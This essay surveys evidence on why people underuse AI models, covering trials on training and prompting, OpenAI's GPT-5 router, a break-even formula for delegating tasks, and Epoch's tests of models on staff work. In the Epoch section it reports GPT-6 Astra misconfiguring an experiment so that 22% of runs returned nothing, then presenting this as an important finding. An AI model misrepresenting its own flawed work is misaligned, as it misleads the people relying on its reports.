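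The scores measure different things, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but the loss was by far the largest among people with no medical training. Medical students seem closer to doctors than to laypeople in this respect. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. A few years of study, like the intermediate level in Claude Code, may be enough to pass on the right details.

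Knowledge of the subject also affects the other two skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, notes that novices may not recognize a wrong or incomplete answer or know what to ask next. A course on writing prompts would not have taught the Oxford volunteer that the suddenness of a headache matters.

Phrasing a prompt is a skill of its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Ask the AI*, list three common complaints: users can't get a model to produce exactly what they need, don't know how much detail to include, and feel that they start from scratch each time. Some people also seem to work better with AI than their own ability would predict. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann that estimated people's ability alone and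 with an AI, and found that these were distinct traits. People who were good at working out what others think and know did better with the AI but no better alone. Perhaps they were quicker to notice what the model had not been told.

The kidney trial comes closest to isolating judgement, since the clinicians didn't have to write a prompt. In 178 cases a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the clinicians corrected only 85 of them. Only 1 of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong because of a bad suggestion. The clinicians favoured their own opinions so heavily that they would have scored higher by accepting everything GPT-5 proposed, though results on tidy written cases wouldn't justify doing that in practice.

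People could learn when to accept an answer if they found out afterwards whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. On average, the pair did no better than whichever of the two was better alone. There was tentative evidence that pairs did better in experiments where people were told how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Programmers get such feedback within seconds, when their code runs or fails, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out what it was.

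## What happened when one obstacle was removed

If an obstacle keeps people from using a model's abilities, removing it should increase use. Two economists tested this in Denmark by telling workers how much time ChatGPT could save them, but the message had no measurable effect on use. Other researchers gave people a short training session in using a model, and OpenAI changed which model answered when the user hadn't chosen one. Both of these changes had sizeable effects on use.

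### Telling workers how much time they could save

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed Danes in 11 occupations that ChatGPT could affect, from journalists to office clerks. They invited about 100,000 people between November 2023 and January 2024 and received about 18,000 complete answers. Each worker saw six tasks typical of their occupation and estimated which ones an average worker could do in half the time with ChatGPT, without lowering the quality.

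The economists then showed 6,016 randomly chosen workers expert ratings of the same tasks, next to each worker's own estimates and with a sentence or two of explanation. A control group of 6,077 saw only a summary of their own answers. The expert ratings came partly from a language model, which applied the method of the 2023 exposure study. The economists also rated all 66 tasks themselves and agreed with the model every time. The ratings assumed GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

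The message closed 14.9% of the gap between workers' estimates and the experts', and more than half of that shift remained two weeks later. But the workers who saw it did not plan to use ChatGPT for significantly more of their tasks. In a follow-up survey, which about a third of the two groups completed, they hadn't used it for more tasks either.

This is weaker evidence against the awareness explanation than it seems, because the message could hardly have had a large effect. When one worker's estimate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, that worker planned to use ChatGPT for only about 1.8 points more of their tasks. If changing a worker's mind has the same effect, the expected rise in planned use is

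0.149 × 0.181 ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points, and that is for someone who had underestimated ChatGPT on all six tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard measured a rise of 1.4 points with a margin of error of about 2.5, which fits both no effect and the expected one. For actual use two weeks later, the expected rise is below one point and the margin of error is nearly four. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect from a short message like this one. It can't show what workers would do if something convinced them completely.

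In the survey, only about 23% of workers who already believed that ChatGPT could halve the time a task took them planned to use it for that task within two weeks. Among those who had never used ChatGPT, 3.3% planned to, although never-users thought it could halve the time for nearly as many tasks as users did (30.6% against 32.6%).

When asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the tool. The obstacles varied a lot by occupation. Financial advisers had no plans to use ChatGPT for 82% of the tasks where they thought it would save them a lot of time, compared with 35% for software developers. After the message, women's estimates moved more than twice as much as men's. Women also planned to use ChatGPT slightly more, but two weeks later they had not done so.

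Information can do more when it tells people where to use a model and they are free to act on it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Every firm received AI credits, access to the best models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

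The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a few big successes may explain much of that ratio. Revenues were also small; one startup that the institute singles out went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. The increase in uses is less likely to be the result of a few firms' success.

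A Danish accountant who learned that ChatGPT could speed up audit reports still had to work out how, and perhaps get permission. The founders already had the models and the training and were free to change how their firms worked, but many of them lacked ideas.

Employers can remove several obstacles at once. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces and found higher adoption where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided in-house chatbots or offered training. According to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, adoption was 83% with such investments and 47% without. These investments weren't randomly assigned, though, and firms where chatbots are most useful are probably also the keenest to promote them, so the true effect is likely smaller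 than the 36-percentage-point gap.

### Teaching people to use a model

The Danes who asked for training may have been right that they needed it. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly divided 164 law students into three groups for an exam in which they had to spot the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, another could choose to use a language model, and the third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Only the training differed between the last two groups, so comparing them isolates its effect.

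Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. The trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group, or about a third of a letter grade. Students with access but no training did no better than those without AI, and wrote shorter answers.

Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, though the estimates are imprecise and greater use can hardly explain the whole gain. If it did, the additional 15% of students who used the model would have had to gain an average of about 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or roughly two letter grades. Either the training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or the trial, with about 55 students per group, overestimated the gain. Even after training, 59% of students chose not to use the model.

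Other kinds of training have done less well. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot. In the first task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs had to meet by video, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. The other half worked however they liked.

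The pairs who followed the protocol averaged 10.7 points out of 22, against 15.6 for the others, and 27% of them produced no document, against 4%. In some pairs, the partners never managed to connect. The grader was a language model that gave longer documents higher scores, which explains about a third of the difference. The remaining difference suggests that the protocol took up time that the other pairs spent on the plan.

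In the second task, each employee wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. Before writing, those who had followed the protocol learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" by giving it context and refining its answers, while the others learned about its features. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the documents handed in, 77% of the thought-partner group's had full marks, against 62% of the others'. But Farach and colleagues chose this comparison only after finding that two-thirds of all the documents had full marks. Also, 55% of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, against 37% of the others. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 35% of the thought-partner group and 39% of the others wrote a perfect document.

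This trial compared two kinds of training and had no untrained group, so it can't measure the value of training itself. One group also worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

A trial with doctors in Pakistan had much more impressive results, but it tested the effect of GPT-4o only on physicians already trained to use LLMs. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave GPT-4o to half of a group of physicians and had all of them diagnose up to six written cases in 75 minutes. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, every physician had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to recognize when the AI is wrong. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, in about the same time per case.

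The trial shows how much access to GPT-4o helped trained doctors, but the training may not explain why the benefit was larger than in the Goh trial, in which GPT-4 barely helped American doctors. The doctors with AI scored within five points of each other in the two trials. Most of the difference was among the doctors without it, who scored about 30 points lower in Pakistan. The Pakistani doctors may have had more to gain, perhaps because the cases were harder for them or their usual resources were worse. To find out what the 20 hours of training added, Qazi's team would have needed a group with GPT-4o and no training.

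Even after the training, doctors using GPT-4o scored 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o alone. In 31% of cases, however, the doctors did better than the model. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and context the model seemed to have missed. A doctor who accepted every suggestion would have got these cases wrong.

The effect of training can also be hard to separate from the effect of access when a study provides both. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, one group of Chinese doctors received five minutes of training and then used GPT-4, while the other learned to search the medical literature and used ordinary internet search. Access to GPT-4 alone could explain any difference between the groups.

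*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) provides indirect evidence that skill at using language models is worth teaching. The experiment randomly assigned people to study an unfamiliar technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Those with the model did better on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at drawing answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people conceptual maps of the subject made the results less uneven. Anand recommends short training in these skills, but the experiment didn't randomly assign them, so more skilled people may also have differed in other ways, such as patience.

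It is unclear whether any of these gains last. Chen and Bao measured them on one exam, Farach and colleagues on one day, and Qazi's team in one session. The researchers in China contacted their doctors again two weeks later, but they sent a questionnaire about the doctors' understanding and use of ChatGPT instead of giving them a new test.

### Do better models need less prompting skill?

Some of what a training course teaches may go out of date. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave school maths problems to several OpenAI models with different prompts. A simple prompt asked the model to think step by step. An elaborate one told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must use only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense.

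GPT-4o got 97% of the problems right with the elaborate prompt, 93% with the simple one and 88% with the bare question. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the 16 guests won't come. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the missing guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags instead of 12. The elaborate prompt prevented this mistake. With GPT-5, the elaborate prompt's rules made the model read problems too literally, and it got 94.0% right, against 96.4% with the simple prompt.

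Khan tested GPT-4o on only 100 problems, so its four-point gain amounts to four answers. The GPT-5 result is more reliable because it covers 1,317 problems and a difference of about 31 answers. But the paper lists the model as a preview version from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which model Khan tested. Both models also scored close to full marks, which leaves little room for a clever prompt to help.

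The result still fits what happened to chain-of-thought prompting. Users once had to ask for it, but reasoning models now do it by default. A user who had learned the elaborate prompt for GPT-4o would have done worse using it after the upgrade than a user who had never heard of it.

Stating clearly what you want is a separate skill, and it still matters with better models. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared bare requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with versions that added a role or rules, some context and a format for the answer. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the bare requests averaged 5.67 points out of 8 and the fuller ones 7.50. The fuller prompts also used fewer tokens in total, because the answers were shorter. Coding scores improved the most, from 4.67 to 7.83, probably because the bare request "Generate code for user input" gives neither the language nor the purpose.

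The test was very small, with four tasks, and the members of the research team who ran each chatbot judged its answers. The scale also favoured answers to the fuller prompts, because it partly measured whether answers met the stated requirements. The general point is still hard to dispute, because a chatbot can't fit its answer to a traveller's budget unless she mentions it, either unprompted or in reply to a question.

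Ghosh also tested having the model ask the user one to three questions before answering. This raised the average to 6.67, a gain of 1.00 point, a little over half the 1.83 points that fuller prompts added. With Claude, asking questions worked slightly better than the fuller prompt. So if chatbots asked more questions by default, users who don't know what to include could get much of the benefit without training.

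### Letting the software choose the model

The largest test of changing a default came with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Until then, ChatGPT users got GPT-4o unless they opened a menu and picked another model, and few did. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 10 August, days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, it had risen from 7% to 24%.

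Software called a router sent questions to the slower model when it predicted that they would benefit from reasoning. Users did not have to know that reasoning models existed or pick one out from several oddly named models.

The router arrived with a new model, GPT-5, whose widely publicized launch may have prompted people to try harder questions than usual. Altman's figures also cover only the first few days, and a single question to the reasoning model was enough to count someone as a user for that day. Still, the size and speed of the jump among Plus subscribers suggest that the menu had been an obstacle. Before the launch, 93% of them didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day, though they were paying for access.

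Even with the router, 76% of Plus subscribers and 93% of free users went a whole day without a reasoning answer. If the router's choices were right, most people didn't ask anything that needed one. But many users suspected that it was saving money, and according to The Decoder, it didn't always pick the most capable model, so more people may have stood to benefit from reasoning than received it. Automatic selection also didn't make people use ChatGPT equally, since OpenAI found the sevenfold gap in thinking tokens among Plus subscribers months after the router arrived.

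On 11 December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes the release note, which gave the reason as "to maximise choice". Free and Go users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

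Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. Reasoning takes more computing, and free users don't pay for it. If the only reason were that people dislike waiting, OpenAI would have had reason to remove the router for paying subscribers too, unless subscribers ask harder questions and mind the wait less. Both motives probably played a part, but the public evidence can't show how much each mattered.

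OpenAI's explanation is plausible for many questions. Someone halfway through a recipe who asks what can replace buttermilk would rather have an answer now than a better one in a minute. But user feedback is a biased guide to whether people want the slower, better answer, because they notice a delay more easily than they notice that a fast answer missed a drug interaction or a clause in a lease. People who would have preferred the slower answer often can't know it, because they see only one. A fair test would show people both answers to their own questions, with the waiting times, and ask which they would rather have had.

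The default model has since improved without this trade-off. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was replacing it with GPT-5.5 Instant for all users, and that the company described the new model as more accurate. A free user who never opens a menu therefore gets better answers than a year ago, at about the same speed.

### How the effects compare

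The experiments measured use in different ways, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| What changed | People | Measure of use | Before or without | After or with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert estimates of time saved | Danish workers | Share of job tasks done with ChatGPT in two weeks | 7.9% | No detectable change |
| Ten minutes of training | Law students | Used the model in an exam | 26% | 41% |
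| Automatic choice of model | Free ChatGPT users | Used a reasoning model on a given day | Under 1% | 7% |
| Automatic choice of model | Plus subscribers | Used a reasoning model on a given day | 7% | 24% |

Training and the new default for Plus subscribers had about the same effect in percentage points (15 and 17), but the default had a far larger proportional effect. It more than tripled the share of Plus subscribers using reasoning and multiplied the share of free users by at least seven, while training multiplied the share of students by 1.6. The default also reached everyone within days. The six-point increase among free users amounts to six million people for every 100 million users, and giving those six million people ten minutes of training each would take a million hours.

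The evidence of a benefit is strongest for training, because only Chen and Bao checked whether people did better work. Altman's figures show that more people received reasoning answers, but not whether those answers helped them. The effect of a default also lasts only as long as the company keeps it, and the company dropped this one for free users in December.

The settings probably account for part of the difference. The law students had the model in front of them and a grade at stake, while the Danish workers had to change how they did their jobs over two ordinary weeks. The results also depend on which other obstacles remain. As an invented example, suppose workers use a model only if they know it would help, feel able to use it and have permission, and that 80%, 40% and 50% of them respectively meet these conditions, independently of one another. Then 16% use it (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5). Telling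 everyone about the benefit raises this only to 20%, while doubling the share who feel able to use it raises it to 32%. This would explain why information did little in Denmark and much more for startups that already had access and training. A new default in a product people already use avoids most of these conditions, because the user doesn't have to do anything.

Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a trial at one of Europe's largest banks that should test how obstacles combine. The researchers plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to training, to emails that encourage AI use and share examples, to both, or to neither. They also plan to measure whether employees keep using the tools, focusing on those who have access but haven't made AI part of their work.

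## Is the gap underuse, or are the models less useful than they score?

Most of the law students who took the training still didn't use the model in their exam, and most Plus subscribers went a whole day without a reasoning answer even after the router arrived. They may have been right not to use these capabilities. If handing a task to a model takes someone longer than doing it themselves, low use reflects a weakness in the model rather than the user. This is the main alternative to the idea that people underuse AI.

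### Slow spread as an excuse

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, rejects the common explanation that companies have been slow to adopt AI because any new technology takes time to spread. He calls this "cope" and thinks it glosses over the fact that the models "just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value". He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, so software that could do what they do should too.

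Patel thinks software as capable as a knowledge worker would be easier to bring in than a new employee. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could start another without risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimates that the AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times smaller. He concludes that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

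Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A human assistant would learn such a task from a few corrections.

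The comparison with immigrants is shaky, because a foreign-trained surgeon may wait years for a licence even though she operates as well as she did at home. Patel's argument is mainly about why AI hasn't replaced workers, and a model that can't do the biologist's job might still halve the time she spends on grant reports. The revenue figure is a year old, and the companies' revenue has grown a lot since.

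Where the models are good enough, though, some spending on them is already on the scale of wages. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated its researchers' median spending on coding agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 each. OpenAI is its own supplier, so the true cost is probably lower, but this fits Patel's view that people with capable enough models use them heavily.

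Mollick holds the opposite view. In September he wrote that the abilities of existing models were "barely being used" and were already enough to transform large parts of the economy. He argues that most people don't bring advantages such as their expertise, taste and willingness to experiment to AI, and that those who do get much more out of it. OpenAI had gone further the previous December, claiming that model performance was no longer a main constraint on organizations.

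The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November, Mollick conceded that AI still falls well behind people in important areas, and that its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. But he still got a lot from a short request, which told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

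Anyone could have typed that request, so skill at prompting can't account for the result. But the result doesn't show whether the business will earn $20,000. Someone who needed the money would have to check the plan carefully before relying on it, so the value of a model's work depends on how long such checking takes.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose that a task takes *T* minutes by hand, that instructing the model takes *p* minutes and checking its work takes *c*. The model succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, the user does the task by hand after all. The average time with the model is then

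*p* + *c* + (1 − *s*)*T*

Using the model saves time if this is less than *T*. Subtracting *T* from both sides and rearranging gives

*s* > (*p* + *c*) / *T*

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate, the lowest chance of a correct result at which handing over the task pays.

Suppose an office worker needs 60 minutes to write a memo comparing three suppliers' quotes. Instructing the model takes 5 minutes and checking its memo against the quotes takes 25, so the model must succeed 30/60, or 50%, of the time for her to break even. Her colleague needs 60 minutes to write a note on whether a contract clause is enforceable. Instructing the model also takes him 5 minutes, but checking the note means reading the cases it cites, which takes 50. His break-even success rate is 55/60, or 92%.

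If the model succeeds 70% of the time on both tasks, she saves 12 minutes on average and he loses 13. He would be right not to use it, even though a benchmark would give it the same score on both tasks. A perfect model would save him only 5 minutes if he kept checking everything. Halving his checking time, perhaps by having the model quote the relevant passage of each case, would help him far more. Catalini, quoted in *Fragments*, makes a similar point about the whole economy. He argues that the boundary of automation used to separate routine from non-routine work and now separates work people can measure from work they can't.

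The formula understates the model's value in one respect, because a failed draft is often partly usable. If a failed draft still saves half the manual work, the average time becomes *p* + *c* + (1 − *s*)*T*/2. Using the model then saves time on the memo at any success rate above zero, and on the legal note at any rate above 83%.

It also assumes that the user checks the output. A user who skips the check saves *c* minutes but has to deal with any mistakes later. With 5 minutes of instruction and a mistake that takes an hour to fix, using the model saves time if it succeeds more than 8% of the time. If the mistake takes ten hours to fix, the model has to succeed about 91% of the time. This may be part of the reason people readily ask chatbots for recipes but hesitate to use them for tax returns.

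OpenAI's data on its own researchers provide some realistic values for *s*. TechRadar reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Multiplying *s* by *T* gives the most time a user can spend on instructions and checking and still break even. That is now about 83 minutes for a three-hour task and 126 minutes for a six-hour task. The longer task can therefore be the better one to hand over, even though the model fails at it more often, unless checking also takes much longer. It may often do so, because work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

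### Why skill and reliability are hard to separate

A skilled user changes every number in the formula. Good instructions raise *s*, practice shortens *p*, and knowing where a model tends to go wrong shortens *c*.

Suppose two people give the same one-hour task to the same model. The first is new to the model. She spends 15 minutes explaining the task and 40 checking the result, and the model succeeds half the time, so she loses 25 minutes on average. The second spends 5 minutes explaining and 15 checking, and the model succeeds three times in four, so he saves 25 minutes on average. Whether the model is reliable enough for this task therefore depends on who is using it.

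The 50-minute difference can't be divided into a part due to her inexperience and a part due to the model, because the gap could be closed either by training her or by a model that asked her what she needed and showed where each figure came from. Almost none of the difference would remain if the model succeeded every time, for anyone, and nobody had to check its work.

Knowledge of the subject also shortens *T*, which works against using the model. If the second person could do the task by hand in 30 minutes, he would save only two and a half by handing it over. An expert may therefore get better results from a model than a novice does and have less reason to use it. (Anthropic's finding that experts succeed more often in Claude Code says nothing about how much time they save.)

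Some tasks have no sensible *T*, because the user would never have done them by hand. Mollick wasn't going to spend weeks rebuilding Eco's library. A failure would have wasted only the time he spent on instructions and checking, so the project was worth trying if *s* times the value of the result, measured in minutes, exceeded that time. A 3D library can be worth a lot to a writer who demonstrates AI for a living, and he can see most of its flaws by looking at it. Few people have many tasks like that at work, so his projects are a poor guide to how much the average office worker is missing.

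GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a model's usefulness can depend on its user. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. He considers it highly useful to people who can set up the task so that this weakness doesn't matter. Feedback collected by one newsletter writer isn't a representative sample, but OpenAI's chief executive also acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with.

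### Giving the models an employee's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

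The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

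The November round included newer models, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so top scores don't guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

Underuse can't explain these failures, because Epoch's staff know the models well, wrote the tasks themselves and wanted to find out whether the models could do them. The test therefore supports Patel's view on handing over whole tasks.

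Epoch's test is much weaker evidence about using a model as a helper. Someone who asked Fable 5.1 for a simpler chart might have had a good one two minutes later, but the rules allowed no second attempt. Work that meets 65% of the criteria may also save an employee plenty of time if she can quickly spot what is wrong with it. The result on "any task" also depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try.

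Tests by other groups give very different success rates, mostly because they set different kinds of work. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT, had workers evaluate AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. Across more than 17,000 evaluations, performance was high on a wide range of tasks and improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and counts a success only if human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best model, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the same model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks in projects that would take an office worker weeks,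 with the information scattered over thousands of messages and files.

Both sides can cite results from this list. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even benchmarks built from real work, including the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval, use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score doesn't mean a model could do a whole job. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as a school might teach to the test.

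### No need, price and rules

Some low use has nothing to do with skill or reliability. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, doesn't find Anthropic's top model appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, so many people lose nothing by not using it. Price mattered more until recently. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* explains that in September OpenAI included its best model in the $20 plan, while Anthropic reserved Fable 5.1 for plans costing $100 or more a month. Fable 5.2 is now on every paid Claude plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but a long agent job can use up a plan's limits. Company rules can also prevent people from using a model, whatever its price. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic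 keep their data for 30 days, which a law firm or hospital might not be allowed to do. Where a manager has to approve each tool, or a professional has to sign off each document, the approval adds to *p* or *c* however good the model is.

### Which part of the gap each view explains

Without measurements of *s*, *p*, *c* and *T* for ordinary workers, any percentages would be guesses, but each view is strongest on a different part of the gap.

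People seldom hand whole jobs to models, particularly long, loosely specified jobs outside software, and the best explanation is that the models lack the ability to do them. Limited ability probably also explains much of the difference between theoretical and observed exposure, since a model's work on a task it could in theory speed up may take too long to check.

Patel's view does much worse at explaining differences between people who do the same task with the same model. Plus subscribers had reasoning models all along, but used them far more once ChatGPT began choosing the model for them. His view also doesn't fit the Danish survey well. Most workers who believed that ChatGPT would halve the time a task took had no plans to use it for that task, although by their own estimate they were well past the break-even point. Many blamed a lack of training or their employer's restrictions. Mollick's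 view fits better here, though his emphasis on individual advantages leaves out employers. Neither view does much to explain the many non-users who told Pew that they simply weren't interested.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would take real tasks from a typical worker's week and time her doing them by hand and with a model. They would then time a skilled user doing the same tasks with the same model, and compare both model-assisted times with the worker's time by hand.

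| Typical worker with the model | Skilled user with the model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loses time | Loses time | The model isn't good enough for these tasks |
| Loses time | Saves time | The worker lacks skill, or the product demands too much of it |
| Saves time but doesn't normally use it | Saves time | Awareness, access, rules or habit |

Charts offer a rougher test outside the laboratory. Epoch found that Fable 5.1 could make its basic charts and now partly automates them. If ordinary offices with the same model do the same within a few months, without any training, then earlier models' lack of ability had held them back. If they still make the charts by hand a year later, even though using the model would save time, they are underusing it.

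## How use changed as models improved

Companies' usage logs span many model improvements, but it is hard to tell from them whether better models led people to do more, because a new model tends to arrive along with new features, publicity and new customers. An experiment with image generators avoided this problem by giving people different models without telling them which one they had.

### Better models and better prompts

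In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked online workers in December 2023 to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person got one of 15 pictures, chosen at random, and either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. They had 25 minutes, had to write at least ten prompts, and earned $8 on top of their $4 fee if their best image was in the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

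The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used a neural network to measure how closely each image resembled the target. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were 24% longer but had the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were mostly description.

The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The better model alone raised the scores by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The rest came from DALL-E 3 users writing prompts that made better use of the model. Those prompts brought no detectable improvement when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2, so a more detailed prompt helps only once a model can follow it.

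The even split is uncertain. The prompting half (0.0079) has a margin of error of about 0.007, which means prompting could account for anything from a tenth to almost two-thirds of the gain. Nobody switched models during the experiment, so it can't show how long old habits last after an upgrade. The workers could also see the target next to each attempt, which made it easy to learn what worked. Someone asking a better model for a legal note gets no such feedback, so the gain from better prompts would probably come more slowly.

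Another group also used DALL-E 3, but without their knowledge GPT-4 rewrote their prompts before the image model received them, as OpenAI's service did by default. Their gain over DALL-E 2 was 58% smaller than that of the people whose prompts mostly went through unchanged. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which is harmful when the aim is an exact copy. Rewriting might help someone who types "a cat" and just wants a nice picture. Software that rewrites a prompt has to guess what the user wants, which a chatbot could find out by asking.

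Jahani and colleagues also use a formula to describe how much effort people put into prompts. If θ is the model's ability, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort, the quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θ*sx*). If each unit of effort costs the user *k*, the best amount of effort is

*x* = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*)

They write that effort rises as the model improves, but this follows from the formula only while θ*s* is less than about 2.7 times *k*. Beyond that point, a better model lets people stop sooner. A weak model isn't worth much effort and a very strong one doesn't need much, so a better model could either raise or lower the amount of prompting in a provider's logs.

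### Longer runs in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly all percentiles below the 99th changed little.

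The length of the longest turns grew smoothly, although Anthropic released new models during those months. If it depended only on what the models could do, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic therefore concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". On this view, turns got longer partly because heavy users gradually came to trust Claude with bigger jobs.

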